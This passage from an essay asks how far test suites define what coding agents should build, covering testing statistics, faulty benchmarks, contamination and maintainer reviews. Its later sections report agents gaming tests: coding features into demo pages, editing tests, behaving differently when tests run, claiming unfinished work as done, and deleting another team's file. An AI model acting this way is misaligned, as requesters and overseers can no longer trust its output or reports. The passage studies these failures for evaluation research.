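A requester who doesn't need certainty can use statistics. Suppose a program fails on 1% of the inputs it will receive in use, and the tester draws n test inputs independently from the same distribution. The program passes all of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So after 299 tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on under 1% of inputs. This holds for programs of any length. Lower failure rates take more tests to rule out, about three million for a rate of one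 in a million.

The calculation assumes that the program didn't depend on the tests. Suppose instead that an agent writes 100 programs, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and delivers one that passes all 299 tests. About five of the 100 will pass by luck, so the agent will nearly always have one to deliver, and that program will still fail on 1% of inputs.

To allow for this, let |H| be the number of programs that the agent could have delivered, ε the highest failure rate that the requester will tolerate, and δ the accepted risk of being misled. A program with a failure rate of at least ε passes n tests with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that at least one of the |H| programs is that bad and still passes is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ if

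n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of code. With the same 1% and 95% as before, the formula gives about 69,600 tests. Nearly all of them are needed because there are so many possible programs, and raising the confidence to 99.9% would add fewer than 400. For a program as long as Stenström's HTML parser, perhaps a million bits, the formula gives around 69 million tests.

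These numbers are enough even if the agent delivers the worst program that passes. Fewer tests may be enough for an agent that chooses sensibly.

The requester can avoid most of the extra testing by using *held-out tests*, which the agent doesn't see while it works. The random tests then can't influence the program, so 299 are enough again. If the program fails and the agent tries again with the same hidden tests, selection is again a problem, but a small one. About 530 tests cover ten attempts, as long as the agent learns only that each attempt failed.

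Failure messages often reveal more than that. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which evaluates a method for having agents rebuild existing apps, found that rerunning the held-out tests on a wrong program could expose the exact text needed to pass. An agent that reads the message can copy that text into the program.

### Nearby inputs usually behave alike

The formula treats every program as equally likely, including those that behave sensibly on all the tested inputs and absurdly on the rest, which real programs rarely do. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Dan Luu argues that in practice "tests often tell you something about nearby states". For example, when Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random programs, finds a bug, simplifying the program that triggered it often uncovers several more. Luu accepts that testing a completely unknown black box in one state reveals nothing about its behaviour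 in another.

Luu spent seven and a half years designing and testing processors at a company that relied mainly on testing, and remembers customers finding only two bugs in that time. One was a manufacturing fault and the other a design error. This is good evidence that testing can make very complicated systems reliable. But expert engineers designed those processors and the company tested them extensively, so it is weaker evidence about an agent working from a short test suite.

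The body-mass program shows when Luu's argument works. Its bug affects every index between 21 and 25, so one test anywhere in that range would find it. A tester who knows that each category covers a single range needs very few cases, at the middle and ends of each range. The argument works less well for a rule with isolated exceptions, such as the leap-year rule.

### What the agent already knows

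An agent also has the prompt and everything it learned in training. Chan and Cotterell account for this by giving each program a *prior* probability, which a language model assigns before receiving the tests. In the formula for the number of tests, ln(1/p) then replaces ln|H|, where p is the delivered program's prior. If p is 1 in 1,000, about 990 random tests are enough, instead of 69,600. A bizarre program that happens to pass has a very low prior, so the same tests are much weaker evidence for it.

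Choosing the tests well reduces the requester's work further. In Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, a language model proposes programs, the algorithm searches for an input on which the likely ones disagree, and the user supplies the right output. It stops once the estimated probability of one behaviour exceeds one half. If each answer rules out at least half of the remaining probability, the algorithm needs at most nine answers to identify a behaviour with a prior probability of one in 1,000. It returns the wrong behaviour if the model gave that behaviour a higher prior than the right one and no answer contradicts it. Poorly calibrated priors limited accuracy in the experiments, but the method still beat an agent without it by up to 22 percentage points.

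Those experiments used *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which an agent has to reconstruct a hidden Python function from examples. It contains 1,114 functions and two versions of each task, one with the function's real name and one with the name "solution". OpenAI's o3-mini first wrote a program for each task from ten examples, and in 1,506 of the 2,228 tasks its program matched all ten. Testing tools then searched for inputs on which the program and the hidden function differed. They found such inputs for 640 of the 1,506, so more than 40% of the programs that matched every example were wrong.

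With more examples and some feedback on its mistakes, o3-mini solved 52.7% of the tasks without the function's real name and 59.5% with it. All 18 models did better when they saw the name. The functions came from well-known programming benchmarks, so some names may have prompted a model to recall a solution from its training. Such recall would still be background knowledge, but it wouldn't help with a new task. These models are old, and current ones would probably guess better.

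An agent doesn't always use what it knows. In one case in *Rebuild Dossier*, the original app let users create and edit records, but the test checked only that three pieces of text appeared on the page. The agent built a page that displayed that text and did nothing else.

A test therefore specifies a task only together with assumptions about who or what will use it. The single duplicates test is probably enough for a capable agent that also sees the function's name, but a search for the shortest passing program would find one that returns [1,3,4] for every input. The test and the set T are the same in both cases.

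### Giving the same tests to several agents

A requester can check these assumptions by giving the same suite to several agents and comparing the results:

1. Each agent, ideally built on a different company's model, gets the same tests and instructions.
2. The requester keeps the programs that pass and runs them on inputs that the suite doesn't contain.
3. Wherever the outputs differ, the requester decides which are acceptable. If some aren't, the case becomes a new test.

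In the duplicates task, this would reveal whether one agent had sorted the numbers and another had kept their order.

Random inputs may not reveal a rare difference, so it helps to search for inputs that do. *BACE* (2026), a method for generating code, gives a language model two programs and the tests that both pass, then prompts it to write a generator of inputs that could make them behave differently. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) sorts a larger collection of programs in a similar way, splitting a group whenever its members differ in behavior on an input.

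*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is the closest study to this check. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The new study replaced the people with five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them and wrote in three languages, making 69 combinations. Each combination received the original specification and 15 examples. The study ran the resulting programs on 200 random tests, and 48 passed them all. It then compared those 48 with a reference implementation on a million more inputs.

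| Failures on 1,000,000 inputs | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 10 to 99 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 18 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

The worst program failed on about 1% of inputs. A program like that has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, so it isn't surprising that one did. Even with a detailed specification, the 200 tests left several behaviours undetermined. But more than half of the programs never failed, which is far better than the worst-case formula would suggest.

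Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. These circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle, because the smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter. Comparing all 48 programs would have exposed the mistake without a reference implementation, but comparing only two might have missed it, because in 87 of the 907 pairs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

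Other research also finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent mistakes would have allowed. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) likewise found that using several AI-written programs can help but doesn't remove shared failures.

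Agreement between agents is thus weaker evidence than disagreement, because models share training data and default choices. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on particular applications, makes this point and describes a faulty translation of a program that had passed its checks. Researchers first noticed the fault when they tried a second model, only to save money, and it produced something different. If the agents agree, the suite may have determined the answer, or they may all have filled a gap in the same way. For example, the six models that misunderstood the request to copy a file would have agreed with one another.

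None of these studies gave several agents only a test suite. Ron and colleagues supplied a full written specification. CodeARC supplied only examples and sometimes a function name, but it compared each program with the hidden function, not with other agents' programs. So it is unclear how much of the agreement among agents comes from the tests.

Research on SWE-bench Verified shows how much work the third step can involve. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests and searched for inputs that made them behave differently from the developers' own repairs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which reviews the results, 260 of the 877 repairs behaved differently, and running all the developers' tests would have missed 215 of these. People examined 77 of the repairs by hand. They judged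 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Some differences concerned inputs whose intended result was unclear, or behaviour that the developers' repair had introduced by accident.

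## What passing the tests leaves out

When a repair behaves differently from the original fix, an outsider often can't tell whether it is wrong. The project's maintainers can judge this better because they decide which changes to *merge*, or accept into the code.

### Maintainers review changes that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers made such decisions about AI-written code. The maintainers came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change, and they accepted it or asked for revisions as they would in their normal work.

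They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems. So even for an established project with experienced maintainers, S has no exact boundary, and whether a change falls inside it depends partly on who reviews it.

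To allow for this, METR expressed each model's merge rate as a share of the human rate. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, for example, the model scores 50%, because 34% is half the human rate of 68%. On average, these adjusted merge rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the share of attempts that passed the tests, compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

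The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- The change didn't fix the issue, or had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

Better tests of behaviour might have caught the changes that had bugs or broke other code, but they would still have passed the poorly written changes, since these could behave correctly. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and were then rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

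The study has several limits, most of which METR points out. Each agent had one attempt, without the chance to revise after a review that human contributors normally get. The maintainers worked without *continuous integration*, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every proposed change, although METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger pieces of work.

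The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. The rate of false acceptances depends on the agent as well as on the tests. The programs that would pass SWE-bench's tests and be refused by a maintainer are the same as in 2025, but a better agent may produce them less often. METR thinks better prompting alone could solve many of the quality problems. So the study is good evidence that these tests leave out a lot that maintainers care about, but weaker evidence of how often current agents get those things wrong.

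### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (2026), by Xinping Lei and colleagues, reports an even larger gap, but of a different kind, for more recent models. The benchmark places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 coworkers. The agent receives a short handoff note for one of 101 development assignments and must get the rest from coworkers and workplace records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check the code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, adds that the agent has eight hours and that the reference solutions average nearly 3,000 new lines of code.

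| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, which explains part of the gap. If an agent had a 63% chance of meeting each of six requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all six only about 6% of the time. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, where the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

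The rule doesn't explain everything. Lei and colleagues also gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests but completed no more assignments than before. In the example with six independent requirements, the same improvement would have raised the completion rate from 6% to about 24%. So the remaining failures probably followed a pattern, and nearly every assignment seems to have included something the agent couldn't do or didn't finish even with the complete requirements.

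Whether 63% is nearly good enough depends on what the other 37% covers. A requester might accept a program that lacks one minor option and reject one that loses data, but a count of passed tests doesn't distinguish between them. Some work that a real company would accept may therefore fail under the all-or-nothing rule. Nobody asked a requester to judge the results, so SWE-CoWork measures how often agents reach T but not how far T is from S.

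Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A requester who relied on the agent's report, or on a suite without those tests, would have accepted that work. One limit is that a language model played all the colleagues, and real colleagues might have answered differently or noticed that something was missing.

### Tests that reject good answers

A company that reports benchmark scores has a reason to look for false rejections, because they make its models look worse. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in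 the tests or the problem description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include type hints in the diagrams it draws. The original developers wrote a helper function for this, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The problem description doesn't mention that name, so a solution that draws correct diagrams but has no function with that name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

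In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, once fixed three issues with a function in a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

These percentages apply only to problems that o3 found hard, where faulty tests are bound to be more common. OpenAI didn't audit the other problems. The percentages correspond to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

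METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample is small. METR's maintainers also judged only whether the rejected change was valid, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution. The maintainers would have refused a change with poor code even if it worked, so a flawed test that rejected such a change didn't count as a false rejection.

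A test can also reject an answer that is better than any the test's author thought of, as with the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 used in Anthropic's flight-booking case. In such a case, the policy might forbid changes to the cheapest tickets but allow passengers to upgrade any ticket and to change an upgraded one. The test's author expects the agent to refuse the change. An agent that upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight follows every rule, but the test rejects its answer because the booking in the database has changed.

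The test's author has to decide whether the airline would accept the upgrade, a question nobody had raised until an agent tried it. Removing unnecessary detail from the test, as one could for `get_annotation`, wouldn't settle that question. Such cases should become more common as agents get better at finding solutions their testers didn't foresee.

False rejections are easier to notice because they show up as failures. Anthropic advises that a task a leading model fails in every one of many attempts is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability. OpenAI used much the same reasoning to choose problems for its first audit. But this method can't find false acceptances, because they are recorded as passes.

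### Four faults in SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had used the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks to flag 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

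It sorts the faults into four kinds. The table illustrates each with the task of removing duplicates, where the requester wants [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,3,4].

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a helper called `count_items`, which the request doesn't mention | T leaves out acceptable programs (false rejection) |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require an error message if the list contains text, but the request mentions only numbers | An agent can do everything in the request and fail |
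| Low-coverage tests | The only test uses the list [1,2,3,2,4] | T contains unacceptable programs (false acceptance) |
| Misleading prompt | The request says that the answer is [1,2,3,4], but the tests expect [1,3,4] | An agent that follows the request fails |

Comparing S and T doesn't fully capture faults in the prompt, because T may be exactly what the requester wants while the request describes something else. In the SymPy problem, the developers wanted all three issues fixed, so the tests were right for them. The person who reported the one issue in the description would have been content with a fix for that issue alone, so for that person the same tests produce a false rejection.

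Showing the agent the tests avoids most of these problems, because the agent can then give its function the name the tests import and notice where the request and the tests conflict. It doesn't fix low coverage, because the tests still check only what they did before.

A requester who hides the tests has to describe in the prompt everything the tests check. In SWE-Bench Pro, the prompt and the tests often didn't match.

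The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents for 4.1%. The true figure could be higher than either, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, and a filter may be less likely to flag a task that many models pass.

Faulty tasks also didn't stop models from scoring well. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the lower of the two counts, then a model that passes 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the same count, only 4.1% of tasks are broken because of low test coverage. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have met requirements that the prompt left out or misstated. It could have guessed them from the surrounding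 code or seen the answer before.

### Models that remember the solution

The problems in both benchmarks come largely from public open-source projects, and AI developers train models on that code. This can cause *contamination*, which means that a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions during training. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter in the web framework Django called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the release notes for version 4.1 describe it.

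OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while a judging model looked for details that they could know only from training. All three had memorised something:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description and reproduced the developers' fix, including the exact new condition.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
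- Gemini 3 Flash received a problem's ID and recited details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

These are among the strongest examples. GPT-5 had the solutions when it asked its questions, but a second judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much of them. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

Contamination makes an unfair test look fair. A model that remembers `edit_only` from its training data passes, so the description seems clear enough to work from. The same model would probably fail an equally vague request about a company's private code, because it couldn't have read the answer anywhere. So high scores on these benchmarks are poor evidence that an issue and a hidden test suite together specify a task.

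Memorization may also have affected METR's results, since a model that remembers the developers' fix will tend to write code that maintainers like. In that case, the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would merge would be wider on unfamiliar code.

### Turning reviewers' demands into tests

Someone who believes the test is the specification can answer METR's result by saying the tests were merely incomplete. If maintainers can state why they reject a change, somebody can write a test for that reason. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by collecting comments in which reviewers of open-source projects had asked for changes and turning those requests into executable checks.

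One such comment was about a new feature in Pydantic, a library for validating data. The feature worked as intended, but the contributor had built it by changing a public format that other programs relied on. The reviewer suggested a way to add it without breaking those programs. The original change would have passed a test of the feature but failed a test that programs written for the old format still worked.

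SWE-Gate contains 303 tasks based on demands like this. Each has a deliberately introduced bug, a *functional test* for the bug, and a *constraint test* for the reviewer's demand. Each task also includes two sample repairs to show that the tests measure different things. One passes both tests, and the other fixes the bug but violates the constraint. In one task, for example, a program that saves data to a file must raise an error when given a type of data it can't save. The constraint is that the error message must name the type. A repair whose error message is just "unsupported data" passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

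In a study by He and colleagues, four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these, about 34%, failed the constraint tests, even though the agents had received the constraints in writing. This supports the use of tests, because the written constraints didn't make the agents comply and the constraint tests revealed the violations. But the percentage doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers built every task around a constraint that a natural repair could violate, and used language models to write the tasks.

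They also show the limits of the reply. Before building the tasks, they removed comments about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that were too vague to verify. A style checker can enforce many formatting rules, but it can't detect whether a function's name will mislead the next programmer. To turn "this is hard to follow" into a test, someone must first decide what would be easier to follow.

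### Readability, fit, security and effects elsewhere

Researchers can measure some of what makes code readable. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, automatically measures verbosity and what it calls "structural erosion", separately from whether the program works. Such measures can show that a program is getting more tangled, but a program can be short and well structured and still confuse the people who have to maintain it.

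Tests are even less likely to show whether new code fits the code around it. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports that agents now write better code, but that in 73 to 100% of their solutions they rebuild functions that a library already provides. A rebuilt function that gives the same outputs as the original will pass tests of behaviour. But when someone later corrects a fault in the library, the fault remains in the copy. A requester could have a machine search for duplicated functions, but only after thinking to forbid duplication.

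For security, there are scanners that look for known dangerous patterns. Anthropic's guide sketches an evaluation for a task in which an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in with an empty password. It combines the following checks:

- Tests that the system rejects an empty password and a missing one.
- Tools that check the code's style, its types and its security.
- A check that the system's log records the blocked login.
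- A rubric for code quality, which a language model applies.

Anthropic offers this list to illustrate the available methods and says that most evaluations of coding agents need only tests and a quality rubric. Even the full list would be of limited use in catching a fault like vinext's mixed-up sessions, because a scanner detects faults that people have already described.

Effects elsewhere are the easiest of the four to test, within limits. SWE-bench reruns older tests to check that a repair hasn't broken something that used to work. Those tests cover only the project being repaired, but a change to a shared library can also break other projects. *WideSWE* (2026) extends the check to 120 real tasks that require coordinated changes in several repositories, the separate stores in which projects keep their code. The best of seven agent configurations completed 42.5% of the tasks, and the agents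 often missed necessary changes or recognised them but left them unfinished. WideSWE's designers knew which repositories each task involved, whereas the maintainers of a popular library usually don't know everyone who depends on it.

Many of the things that tests usually omit can therefore be tested, and each added check brings T closer to S. But somebody has to know about a requirement before anyone can write a check for it. SWE-Gate's constraints came from reviewers looking at a finished change, much as the manager in the lease example thought of a new criterion when reading the second memo.

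### Tests for one change and tests for a task

Many of the faults OpenAI found come from using tests for a purpose their writers didn't intend. A developer who fixes a bug usually writes a test at about the same time, to confirm that the fix works and to catch later changes that break it. Because the solution already exists, the test can safely refer to its functions by name. OpenAI observes that such tests "validate a specific change" and don't set a standard independent of the implementation, but SWE-bench used them to judge every possible solution.

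This helps explain why the HTML parser projects went so well. The html5lib-tests collection doesn't depend on a parser's internal functions, so developers could use it for parsers in several languages. The Next.js tests were written for one program, and Cloudflare had to port them before using them to develop another.

Designers of newer benchmarks have started to write tests specifically to define tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own code, includes measures to keep the instructions and checks aligned. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests whether agents ask a client about missing requirements, provides three kinds of program for each of its 100 tasks: a reference solution, other solutions that behave the same way, and programs with deliberate mistakes. The tests are too strict if they fail one of the equivalent solutions and too weak if they pass one of the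 faulty programs.

This checks for errors in both directions, which neither a single known solution nor a list of failed attempts can do. It takes considerable work because someone has to write several programs for each task before an agent attempts it, although GPT-6 Astra helped write the ones in SWE-Clar. Like the tests they check, the sample programs cover only the solutions and mistakes that the designers could think of, and an agent may still come up with another, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the airline ticket.

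## Whether agents aim at the test or at the task

A weak test does no harm if the agent treats it as a clue to the task and delivers something the requester wants. A capable agent would probably do this with the single duplicates test. But an agent that aims only to pass the test may deliver any member of T, including one outside S.

Researchers can study this without knowing an agent's motives. They can give agents the same task with and without the tests and compare the results.

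### A demo that replaced the library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran this comparison at Microsoft. Agents had to rebuild a data table for web pages, in which users can sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original uses React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the agents had to use a rival framework, Angular. They could read the original's code, which served as the specification. The researchers asked for a library, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own apps, and ruled out a single large demo.

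They also had 222 tests, each checking one behaviour in a web browser, such as whether clicking a column heading twice sorts the column in descending order. The tests ran on a demo page because a library displays nothing until an app uses it. The original table passes all 222.

The researchers used three sets of instructions. In the first, the agent had no tests and had to check its own work. In the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not the tests' code. The researchers told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they dropped that warning and told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered the requirements. Two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, did the task three times under each set of instructions.

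| Agent | Instructions | Tests passed in each run | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
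| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11, the agent had written at least one of the table's main features directly into the demo page. Sometimes the library also had code for that feature, which the demo never used. In other cases the library had no working version, and one run produced no library at all. A run could therefore score nearly perfectly and still give little or nothing of value to a programmer who wanted to use the table in another app.

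The researchers confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. When they did this to the column-resizing code in the library from one of Claude's runs, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. When they did the same to a GPT-5.5 library, all 29 still passed, because the demo had its own resizing code. They repeated this for all twelve features that a library contained but its demo bypassed, and the scores never changed.

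The tests thus got more of the table working, but less of it ended up where the requester wanted it. Claude also took much longer, 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 without the tests, and it dropped some ordinary good practice. All three libraries it wrote without the tests included the file needed to publish an Angular package and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of its six runs with the tests included either.

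Ma and colleagues acknowledge that eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is. The runs also can't show much about the difference between the agents. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of the six runs where it had the tests. In the sixth, it never ran the tests and scored 161. Claude bypassed the library in two runs, and in both it had the tests but not the warning. Even if the warning made no difference, both failures would fall in that group one time in five.

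We also cannot be sure that the tests caused all of the change. The agents with tests also received a working copy of the original's example pages, which may explain some of the higher scores. The agents without tests did not have to supply a demo, so they had no second place to put the code. Asking some agents for a demo without giving them the tests would have helped separate these explanations.

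Someone who believes that the test is the specification could reply that these tests ran on the wrong page. If the requester had written the demo, only code in the library could have made the tests pass. The researchers did write such demos to score the runs that had no tests, but this took considerable work because each agent had given its library a different interface. Connecting one library took 382 lines of extra code. One demo at first supplied navigation that the library lacked, which raised the library's score from 148 to 170 until the researchers noticed. A requester could avoid this by fixing the library's interface in advance, but would then be writing much more of the specification.

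### Partial tests, faulty tests and copied mistakes

Every test in Microsoft's experiment was correct, and a proper library would have passed them all. When a test is wrong, an agent can exploit it or faithfully build what it requires. The table shows these failures in the duplicates task, where [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4].

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a correct but partial test | The requester wants a function that other programs can import. The test checks only a sample page, so the agent writes the code into the page | A test that imports the function |
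| Exploiting a faulty test | The test expects [1,3,5] by mistake. The agent returns that answer for this one list, knowing it is wrong | An agent that reports the mistake |
| Copying a test's mistake | The person who recorded the right answer used a tool that displays numbers as text. The agent writes a function that returns text for every list | A second source for the right answer |

An agent that copies a mistake may be following its instructions perfectly. *Rebuild Dossier* reports two such cases, in different apps and with models of different strength. In both, the tests required behavior that resulted from how someone had measured the original app rather than from what the app should do, and the agents built that behavior into the new version. A test could, for example, require the word "Loading" to appear because the page was captured before it finished loading.

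Two cases show only that this happens. In October 2026 the author, Parker Fawcett, corrected or withdrew several other results in the report, but not these two. One correction concerned an automatic check meant to stop agents from breaking a rule about how they worked. The check had crashed every time it ran and blocked nothing, so it could easily be mistaken for a check that every agent passed.

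### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit faulty tests. The researchers took existing programming tasks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task's description, so that no agent could pass honestly. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a function that recognises prime numbers might have to return "false" for 7. The other version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the function has to give two different answers for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, and they counted every pass as cheating.

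The contradictory tests are the better measure. If a test has only one wrong answer, an agent might conclude that the description is out of date and the test is right, as a programmer who trusts the test suite might. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed an altered test to keep older programs working. That is much harder to argue when two tests contradict each other, because no consistent function can pass both.

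On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when the tests contained one wrong answer and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles whose tests contained one wrong answer. Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by writing code that behaved differently when a test was running it.

Those models date from 2025. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 newer models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same benchmark, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

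| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. A requester could get honest work from one of these models and a shortcut from another on the same imperfect test.

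Whether an agent cheats depends on the situation as well as the model. In TDFlow's 800 runs, reviewers found only seven cases of cheating. Three were on SWE-bench Verified, where TDFlow used GPT-5, the same model that passed more than half of the impossible tasks made from that benchmark. The most obvious difference is that every TDFlow problem could be solved honestly, so GPT-5 rarely needed a shortcut. Han and colleagues also blocked changes to the test folders, let the agents see only the project's files, and repeatedly reminded them to solve the underlying issue. The reviewers may also have missed some cheating as they read through hundreds of repairs, whereas ImpossibleBench catches every case by design.

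GPT-5's good record in TDFlow doesn't establish that it was aiming at the task, because the test and the task seldom required different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this reading, since models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was harder to find. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, but none of the altered tasks had an honest solution, and a shortcut may take less work in a simpler program.

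### Repairs that deleted the feature

A program guided only by a test can earn a perfect score without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues describe a case from 1998 in which an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft did this by producing a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

Tools for automated program repair worked on a similar principle. GenProg, for example, made many changes to a faulty program and kept a version that passed the tests. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard examined the repairs that GenProg and two similar tools had reported. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and most of them amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. If a program crashes while using a feature and no test requires that feature to work, removing the feature makes the tests pass. Qi and colleagues built a tool that could only delete functionality,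 and it produced at least as many passing repairs as the other three.

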